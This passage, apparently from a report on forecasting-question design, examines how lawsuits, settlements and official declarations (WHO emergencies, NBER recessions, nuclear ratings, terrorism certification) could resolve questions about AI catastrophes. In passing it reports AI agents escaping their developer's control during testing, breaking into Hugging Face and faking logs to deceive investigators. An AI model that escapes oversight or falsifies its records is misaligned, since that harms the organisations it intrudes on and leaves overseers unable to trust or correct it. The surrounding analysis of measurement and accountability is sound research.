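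California announced a formal investigation in September. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced on October 1 that the office had served OpenAI with a subpoena the day before. The question "Will California subpoena OpenAI by September 30?" should therefore have resolved as yes, but a resolver who checked the news on the evening of September 30 would have answered no.

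The dates of federal investigations are even harder to establish, because the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, usually keeps its investigations private. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* could refer only to reports that the commission was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. A forecaster would therefore have to predict whether an investigation will leak as well as whether it will happen.

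The public may learn what a state obtained by subpoena only if the state sues. California's complaint, filed on November 16, stated that OpenAI had told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. The company had publicly disclosed 27, according to Xinhua. Duball reports that OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations of its models' activity by September 30. These figures count different things, and one incident can affect several organisations, so a question about "the number of OpenAI incidents" could have had at least three answers that autumn.

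The figure of 80 may be incomplete. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the attorney general alleges that OpenAI withheld details of "the full universe of incidents" and answered the subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the company had been transparent and that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

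### What a judgment against OpenAI would find

*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The first page of the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public-nuisance law.

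SB 53 is not one of the two laws cited there, but it could still matter, because a plaintiff can use a breach of almost any other law, including SB 53's duty to report incidents, to show that a business practice was "unlawful". The state can also win without that argument, for example by proving that OpenAI's statements about its safeguards were likely to deceive the public. In that case, the judge would not need to classify the intrusion.

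The nuisance claim concerns interference with rights that a community shares. A judge could accept it on the grounds that the tests endangered anyone with a computer on the internet, without estimating the damage done in July. Neither claim requires a death, a minimum loss or a finding that a model acted with no meaningful human oversight. A judgment for California would therefore settle few of the conditions in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI announced the intrusion, so a judgment for the company would not mean that the intrusion never happened.

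The size of the penalty would also be a poor measure of harm. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total would be $400,000 if the judge counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, but $5 billion if the judge counted one for each of a million misled users. California courts have considerable freedom in how they count violations, so a question about damage should exclude legal penalties.

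The question's wording also has to fit the kind of trial. California's Supreme Court held in 2020 that there is no right to a jury in civil-penalty cases under the Unfair Competition Law, so a judge will probably decide this case. The question "Will a jury find OpenAI liable for the Hugging Face intrusion?" could therefore resolve as no even if the state won everything it asked for.

Four advocacy groups sued under the same law four days before the state did. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies as defendants. The groups want to halt further AI development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The law requires private plaintiffs to show that they themselves lost money or property. If the groups cannot show this,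 the case will end without any finding about AI agents.

One complaint lists incidents involving an Australian health database, a university library and the Philadelphia police, and cites news articles in its footnotes. This matters if a forecasting question requires two independent sources, because a complaint that repeats a newspaper's account adds no new evidence.

### How long findings take

Five events show how far apart the legal steps can be. The days for Hugging Face run from July 11, when the intrusion began.

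| Event | Step | Days after the event |
|---|---|---|
| Uber test car kills a pedestrian in Arizona, March 18, 2018 | Uber settles with relatives | About 11 |
| | Prosecutor finds no basis for charging Uber | 352 |
| | Federal safety investigators adopt their findings | 611 |
| | Grand jury indicts the test driver | 893 |
| | Test driver pleads guilty to endangerment | 1,958 |
| Tesla on Autopilot kills Naibel Benavides Leon in Florida, April 25, 2019 | Her family sues | About 730 |
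| | Jury finds Tesla partly responsible | 2,290 |
| 14-year-old user of Character.AI dies by suicide, February 28, 2024 | His mother sues | 237 |
| | Judge lets most of the claims proceed | 448 |
| | Court filings disclose an agreement to settle | 679 |
| 16-year-old user of ChatGPT dies by suicide, April 11, 2025 | His parents sue OpenAI | 137 |
| Agents break into Hugging Face, July 11, 2026 | Press reports the letter from 15 states | 23 |
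| | Alabama subpoenas OpenAI | 44 |
| | California subpoenas OpenAI | 81 |
| | California sues OpenAI | 128 |

Only the Tesla case produced a court finding that a company's automated system had contributed to a death, and the finding came more than six years after the crash. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami decided that a defect in the car was a legal cause of the crash. It assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and 67% to the driver, who had been reaching for a dropped phone. That verdict would resolve a question about whether AI "contributed to" a death as yes, but a question about whether AI was "the main cause" as no.

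In February 2026, the trial judge refused to set the verdict aside. An appeal commonly takes another year or more, so a question that requires a final judgment could take much longer to resolve than one that accepts a verdict.

In the Uber case, no court decided whether the company or its software was responsible. The criminal case was against the driver, who had been looking at her phone. The best official account came from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not assign legal liability. It found that the car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her. It listed the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices among the contributing factors. A forecasting question that named the board as its source could have resolved within 20 months of the crash.

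The Character.AI ruling of May 2025 came before the court had heard any evidence. In ruling on whether to dismiss a case early, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. Headlines about such a ruling can make it look as though the court blamed the chatbot.

California's nuisance claim could take longer than any of these. Santa Clara County sued lead paint makers in 2000, in a case that eventually relied on the same nuisance law. A judge ruled against three companies in 2014, and they settled in 2019 after an appeal.

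### What the lag does to a fixed deadline

Suppose a question opens on January 1, 2027, asking whether a court will find that an AI system killed more than 50 people in one incident, and that such an incident happens in mid-2027. Assume that any finding is equally likely to come at any time from three to six years after the incident, which is faster than in the Tesla case. Assume also that only 40% of such incidents lead to a finding, because the other cases settle or fail for legal reasons.

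| Deadline | Chance that a finding would come in time | Chance that the question resolves as yes |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2029 | 0% | 0% |
| End of 2030 | 17% | 7% |
| End of 2031 | 50% | 20% |
| End of 2032 | 83% | 33% |
| End of 2033 | 100% | 40% |

If the deadline is the end of 2031, half of the window for a finding, which runs from mid-2030 to mid-2033, falls before it. Half of 40% is a 20% chance of a finding in time, so the question would probably resolve as no even though the disaster had happened in the question's first year.

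The problem is worse because a forecaster doesn't know in advance when a disaster will happen. If a disaster is equally likely on any day of the five years, a finding would come in time in only about 13% of cases, since a disaster after 2028 can't lead to a finding by the end of 2031. Someone who saw a 10% chance of such a disaster in those five years should then forecast 10% × 13% × 40%, or about 0.5%, which a reader could easily mistake for an estimate of the chance of the disaster itself.

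The question could instead have two deadlines, one for the disaster and a much later one for the finding. Under the same assumptions, setting these at the end of 2031 and the end of 2037 would remove the effect of the lag and raise the forecaster's probability to 4%. But she might have to wait 11 years for a score, and the 40% would still be in the calculation.

### Settlements that leave no finding

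A longer deadline will not produce a court finding if the parties settle. Uber settled with the pedestrian's relatives before they filed a suit. In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with several families, which made a trial on whether the chatbot had contributed to the death in Florida unnecessary. A question that required a court finding would resolve the same way for that death as for one that involved no chatbot. That resolution is a false negative if the chatbot did contribute, and after the settlement nobody has the authority to decide whether it did.

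Tesla's case could also have ended in a settlement. Later court filings showed that the plaintiffs had offered to settle for $60 million. Tesla refused and then lost a verdict of about $243 million. If it had accepted, the best-known American finding against a driver-assistance system would not exist, even though the crash would have been the same.

Companies have most reason to settle when the evidence against them is strong, so the cases that reach a verdict are not a fair sample and probably include too many in which both sides thought they could win. The number of findings can also fall as companies learn to settle. If Tesla's loss led developers to settle 90% of the suits that would otherwise go to trial, up from 70%, the number of trials would drop by two thirds even if the number of deaths stayed the same.

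Governments also settle. In October 2025, California's attorney general ended an 18-month investigation of OpenAI's plans to restructure its business. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists what the state negotiated, including a promise from OpenAI to stay in California. The dispute over Hugging Face could end similarly, with new duties for OpenAI and no ruling on what its agents did.

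Such a deal could also produce a false positive. California often settles consumer cases through a stipulated judgment, which both sides draft and a judge signs. It counts as a judgment against the company, but it usually contains no admission, and the judge has not weighed the evidence. The question "Will a court enter judgment against OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion?" could resolve as yes because of such a document. Criteria that require a finding should exclude judgments the parties agreed on, unless the company admits the relevant facts, as Cruise did when it accepted its criminal fine.

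Lawsuits can also fail on legal grounds. One suit accuses OpenAI of offering a product that in effect practises psychotherapy without a licence, a claim the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) describes as unconventional. A judge could reject that claim without deciding whether ChatGPT had harmed anyone.

### Questions about filings

Someone who runs a forecasting platform might reasonably prefer to ask about lawsuits rather than court findings, because a complaint is public and dated, and nobody can seriously dispute that it exists. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida's suit against OpenAI reached the court at 9:34 a.m. on June 1, 2026, with filing number 249302659. A resolver could check that in a minute, while deciding whether ChatGPT caused the harms Florida alleges might take years.

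The wait for a resolution is also much shorter. The question "Will a US state sue an AI developer over a cyberattack by the developer's own agents before January 1, 2027?" would have resolved yes on November 16, 128 days after the intrusion began.

The criteria still have to specify the subject of the suit. A June complaint by the Florida Attorney General's Office asked a court to "abate what has become a dangerous public nuisance", meaning ChatGPT. A question on whether any state would bring a nuisance case against OpenAI in 2026 would have resolved Yes because of that complaint, almost six weeks before the intrusion and over an unrelated dispute about chatbots.

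The larger objection is that whether a case is filed depends on what lawyers and officials decide to do. Attorneys general have limited staff and usually face elections, so they may sue over a famous incident and ignore a more harmful one. Private lawyers can file many cases at once. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) describes seven suits against OpenAI from the same two organisations, reported on the same day. A monthly count of lawsuits would have jumped in November 2025, although the alleged harms happened earlier and at different times.

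If any private suit can settle a question, someone who has bet on the answer could also manipulate it by filing a weak complaint for the price of the court fee. Limiting the question to suits by a state or national government mostly solves this. The question writer could instead require that the case survive a motion to dismiss, which took 448 days for Character.AI. That would screen out claims with no legal basis but would not test the evidence.

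Questions about filings are still useful for forecasting how governments will respond to AI. One example is "Will three or more states sue an AI company over an autonomous cyberattack by 2028?" The answer wouldn't show how much harm was done, because states could sue over several intrusions that hurt nobody and might not sue after a disaster if the company quickly compensated every victim.

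## Official declarations in other fields: terrorism, epidemics, recessions, nuclear accidents and disasters

Courts decide who is liable, and they can take years. In some other fields, an official body decides only whether a certain kind of event has happened, and insurers, investors and forecasters rely on its decision. Five such systems have been running long enough that we can learn from their failures.

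### Terrorism: the Treasury's certification

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American insurers generally stopped covering terrorism. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the federal government shares insurers' losses from an attack once the Secretary of the Treasury has certified it as an "act of terrorism". According to the Government Accountability Office's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2020), an attack must be violent or dangerous, cause damage in the United States or certain areas outside it, and be part of an effort to coerce the American public or government. It must also cause at least $5 million in losses on the types of insurance the law covers.

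The Treasury Secretary must consult the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security before certifying an attack, but has no deadline for starting a review. Once a formal review begins, the Treasury has 30 days to announce it. As of March 2020, no review had reached that stage.

In April 2013, two bombs at the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured more than 260. Few people doubted that this was terrorism. The Treasury looked into the attack privately, and its last public statement, in September 2014, was that the Secretary "has not determined that there has been an 'act of terrorism'" (Insurance Journal, 2015). GAO later attributed this to the insured losses, which came to only $2.1 million. Ten years after the bombing, Insurance Journal (2023) still wrote that the industry and the public had never learned why the Secretary made no determination.

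WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, described a business with terrorism insurance whose $9,000 claim failed because the Treasury had not certified the attack. But standard policies generally exclude terrorism, so certification could have led insurers to reject claims from businesses without the extra cover. Certifying a borderline attack helps some victims at the expense of others, which gives any Secretary a good reason to avoid ruling either way.

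The Treasury did not certify the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing as an act of terrorism, so a forecaster who predicted early that year that it would certify one in 2013 would have been wrong. The threshold for certification is based on insured losses rather than deaths, so an attack that kills many people in a public square may not qualify.

Congress told the US Treasury in 2015 to study its certification process, including a reasonable timeline. Seven of the nine responses to the Treasury's consultation favoured a timeline, according to GAO, but the Treasury concluded that it needed flexibility. The UK Treasury, by contrast, must decide within 21 days after the administrator of the insurance programme requests a review. The limit was 10 days until 2015, when the government extended it to give the police time to work out whether an attack was terrorism.

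### Epidemics: the WHO's emergencies

The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a "public health emergency of international concern", normally after hearing from a committee of experts. The event must be extraordinary, threaten other countries through the spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response, but there is no numerical threshold for any of these conditions.

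Guinea and Liberia identified Ebola in March 2014, but the WHO did not declare an emergency until August 8, when about 1,000 people had died. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), which reviewed the WHO's response, found "significant and unjustifiable delays". Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) notes that the Director-General had convened the expert committee nine times over another disease, MERS, without declaring an emergency, but did not convene it over Ebola until August 2014. The MERS meetings left a public record of the WHO's decisions not to declare an emergency. Without such a record for Ebola, outsiders couldn't tell whether the WHO had decided against a declaration or had not considered one.

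Pressure from affected countries may also slow a declaration, because a declaration can hurt the governments whose cooperation the WHO needs. The Ebola panel found that travel restrictions beyond what the WHO had recommended harmed the affected countries politically, economically and socially.

The delay over COVID-19 was shorter. The WHO declared an emergency on January 30, 2020, and an independent panel later concluded that it could have done so on January 22, according to Medical Xpress (2021). Those eight days would have decided a question about whether the WHO would declare an emergency by January 25. The declaration also had limited effect. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness & Response's *COVID-19* (2021) calls February 2020 "a lost month" because most governments did not act urgently until cases rose sharply. Forecasting lockdowns would therefore have required a separate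 question.

In May 2026, the WHO moved much faster. Laboratory tests confirmed an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola virus, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo on May 15, and the Director-General declared an emergency on May 17. According to WHO (2026), this was the first time a Director-General had declared an emergency before convening the committee, which met two days later and agreed.

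Even this prompt declaration has two official dates. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) is dated May 17, but WHO's regional office for Africa puts the decision on May 16. The Director-General said it was made "early on Sunday", and early Sunday in Geneva can still be Saturday in New York. A question with a deadline of May 16 would have needed to specify a time zone and which WHO page to use.

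The declaration is also a poor guide to an outbreak's size. On May 17, the two affected countries had ten laboratory-confirmed cases between them, although the Congo had 80 suspected deaths. By November 17, the Congo had reported 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to the WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), and the outbreak was still classified as the same kind of emergency. The amended health regulations include a higher category, "pandemic emergency", but the WHO decided in May that the outbreak did not qualify.

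### Pandemic bonds: a precise test that paid late

In 2017, the World Bank sold bonds meant to raise money quickly for poor countries in an epidemic. Investors would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met conditions written into the bonds, and the Bank would pass that money on. The contracts did not rely on a WHO declaration. For a coronavirus, according to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), they required all of the following:

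- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began;
- at least 250 cases, and 250 deaths in countries that the Bank serves;
- laboratory confirmation of more than 20% of cases;
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries;
- exponential growth in the number of cases.

AIR Worldwide, an independent firm, did the calculations from WHO data. COVID-19 first met the growth condition on March 31, 2020, but the calculation needed figures up to April 13. The firm's report was dated April 16, which was 77 days after the WHO declared an emergency. The Bank allocated $195.84 million to 64 countries on April 27 and finished transferring it by September 30.

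Critics called the bonds slow and complicated. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called them "a dumb idea" in an email, according to Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020). The Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank pandemic bond instrument fails in COVID-19 response* (2020) notes that similar criticism of the payout criteria was already long-standing. The Bank argues that the payment came early for the poorest countries, which had only 0.62% of the world's reported cases when it was triggered. Many of those countries could not test widely, so that figure is hard to interpret.

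An earlier Ebola outbreak in the Congo is a stronger example for the critics. Alliance magazine recounts that the official death toll passed 2,400, but the bonds paid nothing because the outbreak did not meet the benchmarks. The bonds required substantial spread to a second country, and nearly all the deaths were in one. The same World Bank facility did pay $50 million for the outbreak from a separate cash fund, which its steering body could release at its discretion.

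The bonds' conditions were close to ideal for a resolver because they were public and numerical, and a firm with no stake in the outcome checked them. But they were narrower than what most people wanted to know, which was whether there was an epidemic that needed money. SB 53 risks being too narrow for AI in the same way, because it requires that harm come from a single incident.

### Recessions: the committee and its substitute

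A committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private nonprofit, decides when American recessions began and ended. It defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that is spread across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The committee considers income, employment, spending, sales and industrial production, and gives them no fixed weights.

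The committee has no deadline, and NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* explains that it waits "long enough to avoid any doubt". These are the months that passed between each turning point and its announcement:

| Recession | Lag for the start | Lag for the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 5 | 12 |
| 1981–82 | 6 | 8 |
| 1990–91 | 9 | 21 |
| 2001 | 8 | 20 |
| 2007–09 | 12 | 15 |
| 2020 | 4 | 15 |

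In 1991 and 2020, the National Bureau of Economic Research's Business Cycle Dating Committee did not announce that a US recession had begun until the recession was already over. Forecasters have to wait for the committee's answer, but the answer is stable, because the committee has not changed any date it has announced since it was created in 1978.

Many forecasting questions avoid the wait by defining a recession as two consecutive quarters of falling gross domestic product (GDP), which the government reports within weeks. Kalshi's *Recession this year?*, a market on a regulated American exchange, used only this rule. Polymarket, another prediction market, accepts either two negative quarters or an NBER announcement, according to Struct, a site that copies market rules. In Polymarket's market on a recession by the end of 2026, the announcement must come by the release of the first GDP estimate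 for the fourth quarter, due in January 2027. If a recession started after a peak in October 2026, the committee would miss that deadline even if it matched its fastest announcement, which took four months.

The two rules can give different results. The recession of 2001 did not include two consecutive quarters of decline. In July 2022, GZERO Media (2022) reported that GDP had fallen for two quarters in a row, at rates of 1.6% and 0.9%, but the NBER never declared a recession. In 2024, the government revised the second decline to a small increase. A question about two consecutive declines would therefore have resolved as yes on the first estimates and no on the revised ones. Good Judgment Open's *Will the US experience two consecutive quarters of negative real GDP growth?* (2025) addresses this by specifying the first estimate for the final quarter of 2026 and the third estimate for every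 earlier quarter.

The two-quarter rule can conflict with expert opinion, as it did in Germany. German GDP declined for a time while employment rose, and neither the German Council of Economic Experts nor two private organisations that date recessions declared one. Econbrowser's *Recession in Germany?* (2026) explains that Kalshi nevertheless treated its German market as determined, because it used the two-quarter rule.

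Traders may not notice such differences. Econbrowser's *“Recession” Odds* (April 2025) found very similar prices for an American recession on Kalshi and Polymarket. Polymarket's question could also resolve as yes through an NBER announcement, so its price should have been at least slightly higher. A small gap would have been reasonable because an announcement within the year was unlikely, but the post raised the possibility that traders did not understand the distinction.

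### Nuclear accidents: a rating that changed after a month

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale runs from Level 1, an anomaly, to Level 7, a major accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes the scale and circulates the ratings, but the country where the accident happens assigns them. For the worst accidents, the main test is the amount of radioactive material released. Level 7 requires a release equivalent to more than several tens of thousands of terabecquerels of iodine-131.

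A tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi power plant on March 11, 2011. Japan's regulator initially rated the accident Level 4, then raised the rating to Level 5 on March 18 and to Level 7 on April 12. Most of the radioactive material had escaped in March, so the second revision mainly reflected a better estimate of the release. France's nuclear regulator had rated the accident Level 6 on March 15, but it had no authority over the official rating.

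The question "Will Japan rate the accident at Level 7 by March 31?" would therefore have resolved as no, even though the reactors had probably released enough radioactive material for that rating by then. A question about the final rating would have resolved correctly if its deadline had allowed a few months for revisions. The early ratings were still useful because they gave the public an official assessment within days and were clearly provisional.

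Level 7, the highest rating on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, has no upper limit. Chernobyl and Fukushima are both rated Level 7, although Chernobyl released roughly ten times as much radioactive material. The scale is therefore a poor basis for questions about how severe the worst accidents will be.

### Disasters: a database that lost its publisher

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) kept a database of every weather and climate disaster in the country since 1980 that had cost at least $1 billion. NOAA estimated the costs from insurance claims and government data, such as payments for flooded homes and lost crops, and scaled the figures up to account for uninsured losses. The costs included damaged buildings and interrupted business but not medical care or the value of lives lost.

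NOAA adjusted past costs for inflation, so an old storm that originally cost $900 million could later join its list of billion-dollar disasters. Staff also had to decide whether a week of tornadoes was one disaster or several. A question about the number of disasters in a given year should therefore name a particular release of the data, as a question about GDP should.

In May 2025, NOAA announced that it would not update its database of billion-dollar disasters beyond 2024. A forecasting question written that January about the agency's count for 2025 would have lost its source. In October 2025, the nonprofit Climate Central revived the database with Adam Smith, the scientist who had led it at NOAA, and reported 14 disasters for the first half of the year.

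The new version is probably close enough to the old one to settle most questions. But NOAA had not named a successor, so a resolver would have had good reason to annul in June and good reason not to in November. The criteria should have accepted any continuation that used substantially the same method and appeared by a set date.

### What makes a declaration usable

A body that exists before the event can decide faster and arouse less suspicion than one that politicians appoint afterward. It also has a record that forecasters can study, and even a small sample, such as the NBER's twelve announcement lags, is far better than none.

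The body needs a published test, although how precise it should be is debatable. Numerical conditions make the answer predictable, but they can exclude the event people had in mind, as the pandemic bonds show. A general test like the WHO's adapts better to a new kind of disaster, but forecasters have to guess how one person will apply it. The body could reasonably use both, with a numerical threshold that requires it to investigate and a general standard for its decision.

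Most question writers probably underestimate how much it matters that the official body has a duty to decide. If the body can stay silent, a question may resolve "no" because the event didn't happen, because nobody looked, or because officials preferred not to answer. After the Boston Marathon bombing, a one-page notice giving the $2.1 million figure would have removed the confusion.

Deadlines conflict with accuracy. The NBER's committee has never changed a date it announced, partly because it waits for revised statistics, while Japan's regulator gave quick ratings and had to change them. An official body can avoid choosing between speed and accuracy by publishing a provisional finding within weeks and a final one within a year or two. Forecasters can then choose which finding resolves their question. A deadline also needs an event to start it, and the British rule is a good model because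 its deadline runs from a request made outside the Treasury.

Officials can more easily make an honest finding when little else depends on it. The NBER can announce a recession without triggering any insurance payments, whereas the US Treasury's certification of an act of terrorism determines who gets paid. American law gives the National Transportation Safety Board some of the same freedom by barring its accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. An AI investigator would need similar protection if its finding of a "catastrophe" would otherwise expose a company to billions of dollars in claims.

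Finally, either a statute or the forecasting question's criteria should name in advance who takes over if the responsible body closes.

### Could an existing body declare an AI catastrophe?

Existing bodies could make official findings about many AI disasters without mentioning AI. If terrorists used an AI model to design a virus, the WHO could declare an emergency, but its criteria don't require it to determine who made the virus or whether they used AI. A nuclear regulator would rate a reactor accident by its consequences, whether an AI agent or a mechanical fault caused it.

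The Treasury's definition of terrorism fits AI especially badly. It requires an act by "an individual or individuals" who mean to coerce the public or the government. An AI agent that shut down a power grid on its own would presumably not count as an individual. The people who robbed Binance apparently wanted money, which would not meet the requirement of intent to coerce.

The transportation board is a partial exception, since it looks for the cause of an accident and can examine the software, as it did after the Uber crash. It could plausibly find that an automated system had caused a train collision with 60 deaths, but it couldn't make such a finding about a failure at a hospital or a bank.

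The Cyber Safety Review Board might have been the most suitable American body to review a cyberattack by an AI agent. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022 as a group of officials and private experts who would review major cyber incidents. The board had no power to demand documents, so it depended on companies' cooperation. The department dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were examining Chinese intrusions into telephone companies. The board could not have examined the Hugging Face intrusion unless the department had appointed new members.

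Cal OES and the EU's AI Office receive AI incident reports, but neither has to announce whether a particular event met a legal definition.

### Proposals for an AI investigator and a severity scale

In 2016, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled partly on the transportation board, that would investigate serious failures of algorithms and review some systems in advance. No such board exists. The regulator that the pending federal AI bills would create is an obvious place for one, but a regulator that had approved a model might be reluctant to find that the model had caused a disaster. The transportation board is separate from the agencies that certify aircraft and set vehicle safety standards for this reason.

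Proposals for grading incidents are further along. In 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published definitions that distinguish an AI incident, a serious AI incident and an AI disaster. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope with its own resources. This definition is closer to the ordinary meaning of "catastrophe" than anything in the state laws, but it has no numerical threshold, and the OECD did not assign anyone to apply it. A resolver would also have to choose which community to assess, because a small town might be unable to cope with a failure that a large city could handle easily.

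*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, discussed earlier under SB 53, addresses when an incident should prompt countries to respond together. The MIT AI Incident Tracker already uses a language model to classify reported incidents and score the severity of several kinds of harm. The scores are useful for research, but a change of model could alter them, and no official endorses them.

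Unlike a single definition of catastrophe, a scale like the nuclear one would also record smaller events. The Hugging Face intrusion, which missed SB 53's threshold, could have received a low rating for its damage and a higher one for the agents' autonomy. After several years, forecasters would have dozens of rated incidents to learn from. However, nuclear regulators can compare accidents by the radiation released, while AI incidents have no common unit. A stolen model, a discriminatory hiring tool and a fatal blackout would need separate tests, and someone would have to decide which results deserve the same level.

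Suppose an AI board had existed in July 2026, with a duty to publish a provisional finding within 60 days of an incident's disclosure. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, so the finding would have been due on September 14. The board could have used METR's August evidence about the faked logs. It might have found no injuries, losses far below $1 billion and strong evidence of deception. A question about catastrophe would then have resolved as no, based on a published finding that gave reasons.

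No such board exists, so the answer to a question that requires an official finding of an AI catastrophe depends partly on whether a government creates a board. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance that a board will exist in time, and a 50% chance that it would recognise a catastrophe if one happened, should give at most a 15% chance of a finding, even if the catastrophe were certain. Unless some other body could make the finding, it would be better to ask separately whether a government will establish a board with power to investigate AI incidents, and to let a panel judge AI's role in any disaster that happens before the board exists.

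## Casualty and damage figures in forecasting questions

No official body is required to declare an AI catastrophe, so people who write forecasting questions about one have chosen their own figures. Some chose figures that legislators used years later, while others set thresholds thousands of times higher. No public question from 2025 or 2026 appears to use the definitions in SB 53 or the EU AI Act.

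### The thresholds people have chosen

In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2024) invited readers to answer about 30 questions and promised to email them their results every January until 2030. He wanted people with confident opinions about AI to find out how often they had been wrong. One question was how many thousand deaths, or billion dollars in damage, an AI system would cause within three days. Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* uses the same question, with ranges as answers.

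Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* has a threshold of $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths. Metaculus has a similar question with a deadline of 2032, and another with a higher threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), also on Metaculus, resolved as no. Forecasters had given that disaster a 1% chance of happening before 2025.

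Two other Manifold markets use thresholds very different from $1 billion and 100 lives. *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* requires over $100 million in damage during 2026, and *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* has no damage threshold.

One unusual threshold contains no casualty or damage figure. At a 2023 workshop on AI policy, Metaculus defined a "moderate catastrophe" as a disaster, or several within 30 days, that leads a senior official of one of the UN Security Council's five permanent members to make a public statement of concern. A resolver could find such a statement quickly. But officials also comment on minor events, and a government that wanted to avoid panic might play down a serious disaster. Resolution therefore depends largely on what counts as a "disaster", which the definition doesn't specify.

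| Question | Threshold | Harm that counts together | Required role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini | Any number of deaths or dollars | All harm within three days | "Primary cause" |
| Manifold, $1 billion or 100 lives | $1 billion, with each death counted as $10 million | One event | The event would not have happened without AI |
| Metaculus, before 2032 | 100 deaths or $1 billion in 2021 dollars | One event | AI malfunction "precipitated" the event |
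| Manifold, loss of control | Over $100 million | One incident | AI loses control and directly causes the damage |
| Manifold, 1,000 deaths | 1,000 deaths | A linked chain of incidents, with an exception for self-driving cars | "A primary cause" |
| Metaculus, moderate catastrophe | An official's statement | Disasters within 30 days | Not part of the definition |

Questions that combine deaths and dollar damage also imply a dollar value for each death. The value is $1 million in Carlini's, $10 million in Manifold's, and $200 million in the harder Metaculus question. SB 53's figures imply $20 million for each person killed or seriously injured. For comparison, the US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million.

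When a threshold can be met by either deaths or financial losses, the ratio between the two figures affects which one a disaster is likely to reach first. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes an MIT study in which experts estimated the chance of catastrophic outcomes from 24 kinds of AI risk. The study defined a catastrophic outcome as more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". The first two figures imply a ratio of only $100,000 per death, and a $100 billion loss is far easier to imagine than a million deaths. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of such an outcome within five years, which readers could easily mistake for a forecast of mass death. Nobody could score these estimates reliably either, because there is no test for the intangible impacts.

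Manifold's market also adds deaths and damage together, unlike the laws. An accident that killed 40 people and destroyed $700 million of property would total $1.1 billion, enough to count. It would meet neither of SB 53's thresholds unless at least 11 other people were seriously injured.

### What the AI must have done

A question's causal wording can exclude more disasters than its threshold does. For example, a terrorist might kill 200 people with a weapon built on a chatbot's advice. SB 53 covers expert-level help with chemical and biological weapons. The creator of Manifold's $1 billion market would count the attack if the AI planned it or invented a new and much more powerful kind of bomb, but not if the terrorist only used the AI as a research assistant. The 2026 loss-of-control market excludes all misuse by humans. Someone who thinks weapons are the main danger could therefore give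 SB 53's definition a high probability and these markets a low one without contradicting themselves.

Engineering failures cause a different disagreement, over whether the AI or a human is at fault. Under Carlini's criteria, a collapsed bridge counts if an AI system designed it and no human reviewed the design, but not if an engineer signed off on the plans, because the collapse is then the engineer's fault. The Manifold creator took a similar view of a software bug written by an AI and approved by a person, but thought an accident should clearly count if the staff responsible for checking on an AI had neglected to do so.

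Forecasting questions also need to define "AI". *What could small scale disasters from AI look like*, a 2021 forum discussion of a draft forecasting question, includes an objection based on Boeing's MCAS, the flight-control software involved in two airliner crashes that killed 346 people. MCAS was not AI in the usual sense, but a future badly designed aircraft might contain a small AI component that worked properly. The objector wanted the question to separate that case from one in which the AI itself was untrustworthy. Manifold's market excludes ordinary software bugs and narrow models such as speech recognition. This rules out MCAS but leaves unclear whether a crash of the future aircraft would count.

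### What counts as damage

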